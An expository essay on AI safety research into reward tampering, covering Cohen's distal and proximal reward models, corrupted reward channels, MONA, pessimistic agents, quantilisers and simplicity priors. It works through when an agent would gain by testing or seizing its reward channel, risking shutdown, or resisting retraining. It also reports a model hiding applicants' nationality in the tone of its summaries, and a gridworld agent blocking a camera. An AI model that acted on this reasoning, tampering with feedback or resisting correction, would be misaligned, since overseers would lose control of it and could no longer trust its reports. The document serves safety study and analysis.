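The paper test counted against the distal model of reward, but here the same interference helps the agent represent the box as a separate object. When the agent uncovers the lens, the image returns to 0.3. A model in which the box keeps its number behind the sheet predicts this better than a model made only of images. The interference doesn't make the agent care about the box, which has to come from the reward function, which is computed from the agent's beliefs.

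Cohen objects that the remedy works only in a known environment, for which designers would have to write a perfect world-model by hand. The objection seems too strong, because Everitt and his co-authors allow the agent to learn its model in an unknown environment, provided that observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. But somebody still has to write or train the function that reads the learned beliefs, and Everitt and his co-authors claim only that these beliefs are interpretable in principle. If designers train the function on labelled examples in which nobody touched the camera, one that picks out "the box shows a 1" will fit the examples as well as one that picks out "the camera registers a 1". Adding examples with the lens covered would separate those two, but a function that picks out "the designers will label this a 1" would still fit every example.

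### Learning the goal from what people provide

An agent can also try to learn the intended reward function directly, from demonstrations, instructions or corrections. The intended function depends on what the user wants, so the diagram has no arrow from the agent's actions to this function. The user's data can affect reward only by informing the agent's later actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. This incentive can still be harmful, since an agent might interrogate the user by force.

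To learn from the data, the agent needs a *likelihood*, which gives the probability of each piece of data for every possible goal, state and action. The designers must supply the likelihood, because the agent could only learn it from experience by checking it against the intended reward, which it never observes. They might assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this assumption doesn't cover data that the agent has falsified. With a correct likelihood, the agent would discount a 1 on a sheet of paper, as the doctor discounts a reading from a hot lamp. If the likelihood is poor, the agent might accept the falsified data or ignore a genuine correction.

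A different design avoids specifying the likelihood. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. It can learn to predict this from experience, as long as the process by which people give feedback works the same way under the safe policy as under the agent's actual one. Cohen rates a version of this design as more likely to work than similar proposals. He also points out that the safe policy presumably never interferes with the reward channel. The imagined record then contains no interference, so the agent's odds between the distal and proximal models don't change from its prior.

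### How little an agent can guarantee

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves a limit on what an agent can achieve without such assumptions. In its model, each state has a true reward, which a *corruption function* turns into the observed reward. *Regret* is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the actual set-up from the start. If all true reward functions and all corruption functions are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

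The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world. If a state's true reward is x in one, it is 1 − x in the other. The corruption functions differ so that the agent observes the same numbers in both worlds, and it therefore acts the same way. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 80 in one, it earns 20 in the other.

The paper applies this to a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot could suspect that the shower's reward is false, or equally that the shower's reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false. Nothing it observes can show which is true.

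Limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily help. Suppose only a few states can be corrupt, most states are fairly rewarding, and the agent can move about freely. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, it loses 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats reward as evidence of the true reward can do just as badly, because it can't find out which states are corrupt. It settles on the state that looks best given its prior, which may be corrupt.

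### Three reports, one of them corrupt

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns how good a state is only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a reward of 1, the agent therefore never gets evidence that contradicts that reward. It can get such evidence if it can learn about one state while in another, for example from a supervisor's behaviour, stories, or an occasional careful evaluation by a person. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* calls this kind of feedback *decoupled*.

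Let q be the largest number of untrusted states that could be corrupt. An agent that can reach every state can learn the true reward of a given state if it receives reports on that reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states in all.

Suppose the robot receives three reports on the value of standing in the shower, each from a different place, and at most one report is corrupt. Then q = 1, and the number of reports is greater than 2q = 2.

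| Where the robot receives the report | Reported value of standing in the shower |
|---|---|
| Workshop | 0.1 |
| Hallway | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 |

The robot can conclude that the shower's true value is 0.1, because that value requires only the shower to be corrupt. A true value of 1 would require both the workshop and the hallway to be corrupt, which exceeds the limit of one. Any other value would require all three to be corrupt.

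Without the workshop, the robot would have one report of 0.1 and one of 1, and couldn't tell which was corrupt. If two places could be corrupt, both might report the same false value, so the robot would need five reports to be sure that most were true. When the condition holds for every state, an agent that treats reports as evidence eventually loses almost no true reward per step.

The data recover the true reward here only because the designers supplied q. If all three reports pass through the same memory cell, one fault in that cell can corrupt them all. Then q is 3, and the robot would need more than six reports. Adding reports through the same cell wouldn't help, because q would rise with each one. The paper acknowledges that, without a limit on corruption, an agent can't tell a world with no corruption from one in which every report is wrong in a consistent way. It describes the limit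 as reasonable for sensor faults that depend on where the agent is, but less so for a supervisor who makes systematic mistakes.

Most simulated environments can't be used to study these problems because they give the agent feedback that nothing in the simulation can alter. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a platform in which an agent can corrupt the feedback it learns from, so researchers can test such designs in practice.

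### Whether richer information escapes the channel

Cohen applies his argument about the reward channel to any information an agent receives about its goal. He thinks richer information than rewards won't remove the problem as long as the agent also has to learn how the world works.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, an agent infers a goal from a person's demonstrations, which a camera or keyboard has to record. Cohen and colleagues include this among the approaches that concern them. The agent may conclude that its goal is what the person was trying to achieve, or that it is whatever would make the recorded actions look successful. If it concludes the second, it would benefit from controlling the record.

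Cohen argues that designers can't instead tell the agent the long-term value of each action, because they don't know these values, least of all for the inventive plans that would make an advanced agent useful. They could only say which actions seem promising to them, and an agent that learned from this would behave much like a program that imitates a person choosing the most promising action.

People could also rate hypothetical sequences of events. Cohen imagines a rater who reads a long record of an agent's actions and observations. Some of the actions secretly start programs that seize power for the agent, but the observations look normal, so the rater gives a high rating. The agent learns from such ratings that a situation is good if a person who saw only the record would approve of it. It then has an incentive to create other agents that make the record look good.

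These examples show convincingly that no kind of data removes the ambiguity by itself, but less convincingly that the agent will settle on the proximal goal. If the agent treats the information only as evidence, interference leaves the two goals equally well supported. The outcome then depends on what the designers built in, such as a limit on how many reports can be false or a likelihood that covers falsified data.

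Building the right assumptions into an agent is hard when its world-model doesn't exist yet. Cohen describes one attempt, *inverse reward design*, in which the agent treats the reward function from its training as a clue to what its designers wanted. It assumes they chose this function from a limited set of options because it would teach the agent to do well by their real standard. To draw the right conclusion, the agent has to know which options they had, including which ways of delivering reward they could physically build. Cohen has tried to specify that set but has not found a satisfactory way, even in theory.

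## When testing and intervention pay for the agent

The agent could put a sheet of paper in front of the camera to find out whether the distal or the proximal model is right. Assumption 2 in Cohen's argument implies that an advanced agent will run such a test if it expects to gain more reward from the answer than it loses by testing, and assumption 4 is that this loss is small. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how plausible the agent finds the proximal model, how far ahead it plans and what it risks.

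### The value of a test

Let p be the agent's prior weight on the proximal model, H its horizon in steps, and c the reward it gives up by testing. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step and a controlled reward channel yields 1. Suppose for now that the agent can test and take control without risk.

An agent that never tests expects 0.8H under both models, because they agree as long as nobody disturbs the channel. An agent that tests goes back to work if the distal model turns out to be right, and ends up with 0.8H − c. If the proximal model is right, it takes control and gets H − c. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

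(1 − p)(0.8H − c) + p(H − c) = 0.8H + 0.2pH − c

so testing pays when

0.2 × p × H > c

Suppose a test costs 1, slightly more than a step of honest work.

| Horizon H | Testing pays if p is above | Prior bias that would prevent the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never pays | none needed |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 4 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | about 8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | about 18 bits |

Each bit of bias halves the weight of the proximal model. An agent that plans a million steps ahead will therefore test a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false. If it had to choose without testing, and expected no reward from taking control under the distal model, it would take control only if p were above 0.8.

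On Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of an agent that considers one model a billion times more likely than the other and counts only its next five rewards. This agent clearly shouldn't test. If it had to give up 1 unit of reward to test, it would need a horizon of more than five billion steps to make testing worthwhile, or about 158 years at one step a second. If it had to give up only 0.001 units, five million steps would be enough, or about 58 days. A strong prior therefore gives much less protection if the agent can find a test that gives up little reward.

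Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a test that requires it to give up little, and he doubts that human operators could block every such test. Anyone who says that the agent must give up a lot to test its models has to rule out every test that requires less. The paper test seems to require little under both models. If the proximal model is right, the agent gets more reward from a sheet with a 1 on it than from working, as long as the sheet is in front of the camera. If the distal model is right, the agent loses little except time. The agent may even learn which model is right without running a test itself, if an engineer happens to check the camera with a test card.

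An agent doesn't need to do this arithmetic explicitly to behave as assumption 2 predicts. Cohen says designers could program the reasoning in, or training could search through policies for one that behaves this way. He thinks an agent that chooses badly what to learn about would find it hard to act very competently in the world. Still, he allows a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents that careless groups run, and a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30% of them. He set these figures generously high. For a failure in at least 90% of these agents, his figures are 5% for assumption 2 and 3% for assumption 4.

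### The risk of being shut down

Now suppose there is a probability q that people notice the test and shut the agent down, after which it gets no reward. Testing then pays when

(1 − q)(0.8 + 0.2p)H − c > 0.8H

With a horizon of a million steps and a cost of 1, the threshold for p rises quickly.

| Chance that the test leads to shutdown | Testing pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000005 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000009 |
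| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 20% or more | never pays |

A longer horizon doesn't remove this effect, because the agent also loses more reward if it is shut down. For very long horizons the threshold is about 4q/(1 − q), however much reward the agent gives up to run the test.

Putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera may look harmless, so the agent probably faces more risk later, when it tries to take control. Suppose a takeover succeeds with probability s and failure means no more reward. An agent that knows the proximal model is right can expect 0.8 a step from working or s a step from attempting a takeover. If s is below 0.8, it keeps working, and the test was not worth running because the result wouldn't change what the agent did. If s is 0.9, the gain is 0.1 a step instead of the 0.2 it would be if s were 1, and the threshold for p doubles to 0.00001.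 This agrees with Cohen's view that agents too weak to take over would gain little by interfering.

The comparison assumes that people would let an honest agent work for the whole million steps. A host of the podcast points out that people might switch the agent off once they have finished with it. If they plan to do so after 1,000 steps, honest work is worth 800, while lasting control is worth a million. An attempt to take control then has the higher expected reward even if its chance of success is only 0.1%. The threat of shutdown therefore deters an agent only if it expects to keep running when it behaves well.

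Designers could also give higher rewards for honest work. If honest work earned 0.99 per step, an agent with a secure job would attempt a takeover only if it were more than 99% sure of success. But if most of the agent's actions earn close to the maximum, the rewards carry little information about which work is better.

### Agents with short horizons

A myopic agent has little to gain from a test because it has so few steps in which to use the answer. Cohen and colleagues formalised one version of this in 2019. They divide the agent's life into episodes of m steps, and the agent maximises

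V = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(m−1) ]

where the rewards all come from the current episode. The sum can't exceed m, however long the agent goes on running. The agent still learns from every earlier episode, so it doesn't have to start each one in ignorance. Cohen and colleagues prove that its expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of what a human would earn in its place, or exceeds it.

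Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve its rewards in an hour-long episode, but longer episodes make him nervous. He also warns that something physical has to end the episode. If that is a clock, the agent might break it and go on collecting rewards. Designers should therefore consider how long it would take to break the clock, which may be much less time than conquering the world.

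A short horizon also makes shutdown a weaker deterrent. With H = 5, a test that lowers reward by 0.1 is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.1. An agent that can hold up a sheet within those five steps may do so to collect a few undeserved rewards, since it ignores later losses. A short horizon may therefore allow minor, visible tampering while removing the reason to make it permanent.

The obvious loss is long-term planning, which is much of what people want from an advanced agent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer supply the foresight instead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation s, their method trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

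r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can learn the early steps of a long plan if the overseer judges each step to be a good idea when the agent takes it.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has a reason to influence all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has a reason to influence only the present situation and its present reward and approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the person who gives the approval, but it no longer gains from an early action that makes undeserved rewards easier to get later.

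### The blocked camera

One experiment uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step reduces the total by 0.01, so pushing in the second box increases the total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

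The agent gets the reward whenever a box drops into the hole, and this camera only determines when the episode ends. Blocking it is therefore more like breaking Cohen's clock than like showing the camera a false number.

The researchers based the approval on how valuable each situation was, as estimated by a policy that already did the task properly. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. Random noise in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, and doing the task well required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

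The experiment isolates the effect of the horizon. The agents used value iteration, a method that calculates the value of every situation from a complete description of the environment. They had no uncertainty about where reward came from, so they had nothing to test. The approval also came from a policy that already behaved correctly. Designers won't have such a policy for tasks that nobody knows how to do.

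Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models to review loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for some applicants than for others. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

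The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the summary, and the quality of that decision was used as the approval for writing the summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. So an overseer who waits to see the outcome before giving approval restores the incentive that the short horizon removed.

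MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary training, which optimises the total directly. In a programming task where the model wrote its own tests and then the code to pass them, MONA earned less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The more serious drawback is that MONA can miss good plans that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. They think their method could still exceed human performance, but they don't recommend it for current systems because they consider the risks too limited to justify the drawbacks.

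They also concede that MONA removes an incentive during training but doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave. A policy trained one step at a time can still act coherently over many steps, just as a language model trained only to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph. If the policy has acquired long-term goals in some other way, the calculation for a short horizon doesn't apply.

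### Pessimistic agents

Cohen has designed an agent that plans far ahead but violates assumption 2. It keeps a set of world-models that explain its history reasonably well. It scores each plan by the lowest reward that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan with the highest score.

In the calculation above, honest work yields 0.8H under both models. Testing yields H − c if the proximal model is right and 0.8H − c if the distal model is right. The second value is the worst case, and it is less than 0.8H, so the agent never tests. This holds even if p is 0.99, as long as the distal model is still in the set.

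A test card could accidentally show the agent that reward follows the camera, and the distal model would then no longer explain the history. People's safety would then depend on some other plausible model that predicts a bad result from a takeover. Cohen proposes including so many hypotheses that, for any drastically new course of action, at least one predicts low reward.

An agent this cautious might never do anything, so Cohen gives it a human mentor. When every option looks bad, the agent asks the mentor to act in its place, and it learns that the things people normally do don't end in disaster. It eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. How much more it can earn depends on how pessimistic it is. Cohen expects it to outperform people, because observing them lets it make many confident predictions about actions that are only slightly new. The agent rejects the plans that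 differ most from anything it has seen, including the good ones.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar caution to the goal itself. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, several goals may fit the reward function the designer supplied, and the agent plans to avoid doing badly by any of them.

On the podcast, Cohen recommends a practical version of pessimism called RAMBO, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes. One neural network searches for actions with high reward, while another adjusts the model of the world to make the predicted reward low, as long as the model still fits the recorded data. The three researchers tested RAMBO on learning from a fixed set of past experience. Cohen finds it plausible that a much larger version would be both safe and superhuman, but that is a guess about systems far beyond those tested.

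### Staying close to a trusted policy

A *quantiliser*, a design by Jessica Taylor, starts from a policy that people already trust, such as an imitation of a human, and picks at random from the best-scoring courses of action that policy might take. If it uses the top 10%, no course of action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If a person would start tampering with the reward channel once in a billion tries, a quantiliser based on that person would do so at most once in 100 million, however long its horizon and however easy the test.

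Using a smaller fraction gives better performance and weaker protection. Cohen thinks even a one-in-a-trillion quantiliser would probably be safe if it had an exact model of human behaviour. But even a good imitator always has some uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, it might assign a one-in-a-million probability to a scheme for taking power because it can't rule out that a person would try it. A one-in-a-trillion quantiliser can raise that probability by a factor of up to a trillion, so it could choose the scheme every time.

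Cohen suggests an imitator that assigns probability only to actions it is confident a human would take, and asks for a demonstration with the remaining probability. That would keep the quantiliser within familiar behaviour but would require more help from people. He also worries that staying close to human behaviour severely limits what the agent can do, so developers who want more may drop the restriction. He would prefer that everyone stick with plain imitation, reasoning that no human has ever taken over the world and an accurate imitator wouldn't either.

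### Agents that stop learning about their goal

Designers can also make the test impossible. Cohen describes an agent that stops receiving rewards and knows it. From then on, it maximises the reward it would have received. No observation can separate the two models after that, so the agent has no reason to run a test and keeps the weights it had already given them.

But it may still interfere. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.2 to the proximal model and 0.8 to the distal one. Honest work keeps the box at 0.8, which is worth 0.8 under both models. If the agent also puts a 1 in front of the camera permanently, the weighted value is

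0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84

so it covers the lens without testing anything. However, a takeover that ruined the world and brought the box down to 0 would be worth only 0.2. Cohen expects a very capable agent to pursue both goals at once, spending vast resources on guarding the sheet of paper and vast resources on making the world better. Because each model's reward is between 0 and 1, neither goal can completely swamp the other unless its weight is very small.

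This agent's safety depends on it keeping substantial weight on the distal model. It also can't correct a mistaken idea of its goal. Cohen puts a proposal by Rohin Shah in the same group. Shah's agent assumes that someone arranged the world for a purpose before the agent started running, and tries to infer that purpose from what it finds. It can keep discovering facts about the original arrangement, but the total it can learn is limited. Cohen expects few developers to give up continual learning without a specific reason, because it is so useful.

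### Reasons to intervene without the proximal model

An agent that never considers the proximal model may still want to control the reward channel, just to protect its present values. Quintin Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Suppose the robot that has come to care about putting trash in cans expects to collect a million pieces if its values stay as they are and none if people retrain it, and it thinks retraining has a 10% chance of happening. Secure control of the button is then worth 100,000 pieces of trash to it, minus whatever it must give up to get that control. The weight p doesn't appear in this calculation, so a strong prior against the proximal model wouldn't weaken the robot's incentive to take control.

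Some of the designs above would still reduce the danger. A robot that counts only the next few pieces of trash has little reason to prevent retraining next month. Ending the training for good would remove the threat from the button, though the robot might still have reason to stop people from replacing it. A pessimistic robot is harder to predict, because it may treat both retraining and resistance as disasters.

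An agent certain of the distal model might also seek power to keep the number on the box high. Cohen considers this good behaviour by definition, but that is reassuring only if the box is a perfect measure. With an ordinary measure, an agent could have the right model of its reward and still do great harm.

### When the objective itself is wrong

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study this possibility in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, designers specify an objective, and the agent then learns about its environment and chooses the policy that scores highest. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them. The agent knows its objective from the start, so it has no distal and proximal models to test.

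Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best average result of any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. For example, if a coding agent working on an electricity grid did nothing useful, the grid would keep running as it does today. The second is the result when a very capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. They call a result catastrophic if its average value to the designers falls below a chosen threshold between the baselines, whether or not anyone dies.

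Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designers' wishes that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p_att

Here p_att is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about an outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this average is highest. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an unrelated objective. Formally, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips whose chances of heads are those two values, with half a standard deviation added to the lower one. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, and that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible.

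If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower value is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p_att is one in a billion, a safe objective must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which isn't obviously infeasible. Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far greater. They suggest that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe, and that the designers might have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes in case some prove unattainable.

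This result depends heavily on the assumption that outcomes are unrelated, but people generalise easily from one power cut to another. A further theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value, but still treats different groups as unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't lower the requirement much, using a special case in which a group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. That condition seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", which an agent could reach in many ways. If a capable agent could almost always reach some such group, p_att would be close to 1, and the same numbers would give a minimum of only about 4 bits.

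Cohen is more optimistic about imperfect objectives. He thinks that truly maximising a person's satisfaction isn't quite what we want, but would require a world that is at least pretty good. Satisfaction might carry over from familiar situations to new ones in just the way that Marklund and colleagues' assumptions exclude, so their theorem doesn't refute him. It does show that his argument needs some such connection, because a perfect distal model won't help if what it tracks is close to unrelated to what people value.

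They also prove that limiting the agent can help. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their results, then however few bits the designers provide, the agent can do better than the uninformed baseline with some objective and some limit on optimisation. The limit penalises the agent for moving away from those policies, much as a quantiliser stays close to a trusted one. The theorem doesn't specify how strict the limit should be, and too loose a limit would bring the danger back.

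All of these results concern a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers might do better by updating the objective as they watch the agent, or by letting the agent ask them what they want. But an agent with a long horizon would then have a reason to test the channel that carries their answers.

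## Whether priors favour the intended model

If past rewards don't change the odds between the distal and proximal models, the agent's choice depends on its prior odds. Cohen's assumption 3 is that an advanced agent is unlikely to have a large prior bias against the proximal model. The agent only has to find that model plausible enough to be worth testing; it doesn't have to favour it. Cohen thinks older discussions of AI risk were wrong to assume that a reinforcement learner would consider only proximal models.

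In the earlier example of an agent that plans a million steps ahead, a bias of about 18 bits was enough to prevent the test.

### Counting bits

One common kind of prior favours simple hypotheses. *Algorithmic information theory* makes "simple" precise by asking how long a computer program has to be to produce something. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical record of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than the record itself. The same measure applies to a world-model, which is also a program. If ℓ(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the model ν, a simplicity prior sets

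w(ν) ∝ 2^(−ℓ(ν))

Each extra bit of description halves a model's weight. The prior odds between the two models are therefore

w(μdist) / w(μprox) = 2^(ℓ(μprox) − ℓ(μdist))

If the proximal model is 10 bits longer, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal model. At 20 bits, they are about a million to 1. Only the difference in length matters, so anything both models have to describe cancels out.

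### An agent that has only seen chess

Cohen thinks assumption 3 fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards and played chess. Its distal model describes a world consisting of a chessboard, with a reward for winning. Its proximal model describes the Earth, a computer somewhere on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records whether the agent has won.

Suppose the Earth, the computer and the cell add only 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of plain text. Even this unrealistically low figure makes the odds for the distal model 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰¹ to 1. With the reward figures from the earlier calculation, a test that gives up one unit of reward would be worthwhile only for an agent with a horizon of more than 5 × 10³⁰¹ steps. On Hear This Idea, Cohen concludes that a rational agent in this position would spend no time on the question and would assume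 the distal model is correct.

A proximal model could leave out the Earth and instead contain a hidden number that always copies the result on the board, with reward equal to that number. This takes only a few extra bits, but the model then predicts the same reward as the distal model for every sequence of moves, so an agent that planned with it would just play chess. The two models lead to different plans only if the proximal one includes some way for moves to change the number without winning, and describing the people and machines that make this possible takes many bits.

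Some useful work also happens in small artificial worlds. Cohen mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. He doesn't think that keeping AIs in such worlds will protect people from very advanced agents. Someone had to notice that solving these narrow problems would be valuable, but an AI strong enough to be dangerous could find such problems itself, so operators with real-world goals would have little reason to confine it to one. But this is a prediction about what operators will find convenient, and a developer who wanted the protection could still choose a narrow problem and do the extra work.

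The chess agent's bias also depends on the agent having learned only from chess. Cohen expects developers to build many advanced agents on pretrained world-models. If a chess agent's world-model already describes the Earth and its computers, both hypotheses about reward can use that description, and the 1,000 bits cancel.

### An agent that already models cameras

Now suppose the agent works in the office with the magic box. To predict what it will see, it has learned a million-bit description of the office's desks, screens, wires and people. This description already includes the box and the camera. The distal model only has to add a pointer to the number on the box, and the proximal model a pointer to the number in the camera's image.

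If the description contains 1,024 quantities and every pointer has the same length, each pointer takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The two models are then equally long, so the prior odds are even. Pointers might instead be shorter for quantities that the agent uses often. If the pointer to the camera takes 7 bits and the pointer to the box takes 12, the 5-bit difference gives odds of 32 to 1 for the proximal model. Swapping the lengths reverses these odds, and in both cases the difference is much smaller than 18 bits.

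Cohen made the same point in the Hear This Idea interview. He said that once an agent's tasks require it to understand computers, cameras and the infrastructure around it, the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera no longer takes much extra information to represent.

The distal model is not necessarily at a disadvantage when the reward depends on people rather than on a box. A full account of what satisfies someone might take thousands of bits, but both models need it. Although "the key she presses" is a short phrase, the proximal model has to predict which key she will press in order to fit the past rewards, and that requires the same account. The distal model does need extra bits if the designers want the agent to pursue something other than her actual judgement, such as what she would approve of if she knew all the facts. The rewards follow the judgement she actually makes, so a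 model of her better-informed judgement would also have to describe how the two judgements differ.

### Why no prior is neutral

Designers who hope to avoid the problem with an even-handed prior have more than one to choose from. The earlier list of models for the magic box had one distal model and four proximal ones. The distal model gets 20% if all five models have equal weight, but 50% if the two kinds of model do. Listing the lens and the image sensor separately lowers the 20% to about 17%, even though the room is unchanged.

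The length of a description depends on the language, so counting bits is less objective than it seems. To describe the office, language A might have a short word for the box and describe the camera's number in relation to it, while language B might have a short word for the agent's input and describe the box as the cause of that input.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the box | "box": 5 bits | "cause of the input": 13 bits |
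| Number in the camera's image | "image of the box": 13 bits | "input": 5 bits |
| Prior odds | 256 to 1 for the distal model | 256 to 1 for the proximal model |

An agent using either language would predict the same rewards as long as nobody covered the lens.

A theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another through a translator, so changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. This is somewhat reassuring for the chess agent, because a realistic description of the Earth is probably much longer than a translator between two ordinary languages. The theorem doesn't help in the office example, where the translator might take thousands of bits and the models differ in length by only eight.

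The number on the box and the number in the camera's image are both ordinary physical quantities, so a prior that favours natural goals over contrived ones gives no reason to prefer either. Almost any sensible language may give natural goals shorter descriptions, but that would only favour "the number on the box" over contrived goals such as "the number on the box until next March, and the opposite afterwards".

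Neural networks have no explicit description language, but their architecture and training method determine which patterns they learn easily. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) reports the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a bias towards short programs. If he is right, the arithmetic of pointers applies roughly to real networks, although nobody deliberately chose their implicit description language.

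The same work argues that policies which come close to maximising reward have short descriptions. That is plausible for a program that can already plan, because "choose whatever leads to the most reward" adds little to its length. The argument is about how the program behaves, not which model of reward it uses, so it doesn't show that simplicity favours the camera over the box. It does suggest that a general preference for simple policies won't rule out reward maximisers.

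### Whether a strong bias would make the agent less capable

Cohen's main argument for assumption 3 is that an agent would be dogmatic if it rejected the proximal model without looking at the evidence. Cohen thinks history shows that dismissing reasonable hypotheses in this way makes people less competent. Such an agent would probably reject many other reasonable hypotheses too, so it would be unlikely to become advanced enough to be dangerous.

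He allows, again generously, a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35% of the very advanced agents that careless groups run. He allows a 10% chance that it fails for at least 75% of them, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

The argument works well if the bias comes from a general reluctance to consider longer hypotheses. Suppose each extra bit divided a model's weight by 1,000 instead of by 2. A proximal model five bits longer than the distal one would then start at odds of 10¹⁵ to 1 against. But so would every other hypothesis with five extra bits, including true ones about medicine or engineering. One observation that favours such a hypothesis by 99 to 1 is enough to put it ahead of its rival under the ordinary prior, but the harsher prior would require eight such observations.

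Designers could also make the bias narrow, for example by penalising by 30 bits every model in which reward depends on the reward channel, and leaving the rest of the prior alone. The agent could still learn how cameras work, repair one, and notice when an image is false. While the channel works and nobody disturbs it, the agent would also earn as much reward as an agent without the bias, because the same work earns reward under both models. Selecting agents for performance in training would therefore remove neither this bias nor one in favour of the proximal model.

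The narrow bias reduces the agent's reward only in situations where the two models predict different things. For example, an agent convinced of the distal model would miss the chance to earn reward by holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. This makes it less capable as measured by total reward, but it is still doing the job its designers intended. Cohen's argument treats competence as a single quality that dogmatism lowers, but in this case dogmatism lowers it only by the first measure.

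A narrow bias has two other difficulties. A 30-bit penalty on the proximal model gives odds of about a billion to 1 against it, and each surprise that favours that model by 99 to 1 removes about 6.6 bits. Five such surprises, perhaps from a faulty camera, would be enough to reverse the odds. The penalty can therefore stop the agent from testing the models on purpose, but it won't last if such evidence arrives by accident. Designers also need a way to find the models they want to penalise, and a world-model may have no part labelled "reward channel".

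So the dogmatism argument is a good reason to doubt that a general-purpose agent will have a large bias against the proximal model by chance, but a weaker reason to think that designers couldn't create such a bias.

### A penalty on memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen and colleagues tried to create such a prior by penalising a property a computer can measure. Their agent works in the sealed room described earlier and counts only the current episode's rewards, so anything it causes outside happens too late to affect those rewards.

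That holds for the rewards the operator *gives*. The agent might instead hypothesise that the reward the computer has *stored* is what counts. It could then try to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the record. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a diagram in which an agent has no reason to behave badly doesn't show that the agent will behave well. The agent plans with the world-model it has learned, which may differ from the designers' diagram.

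Their prior is meant to make the agent prefer models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each world-model is a program that runs in two alternating phases. During an episode, it reads the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards, using at most ℓ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't put out anything. The prior weight includes the factor

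w ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

A program that only has to track the room can wait until the episode is over to work out what happened outside the room. If a program makes this episode's rewards depend on outside events, it has to simulate those events while memory is scarce. If that takes 50 extra cells and β is 0.01, the program's weight is multiplied by 0.01⁵⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

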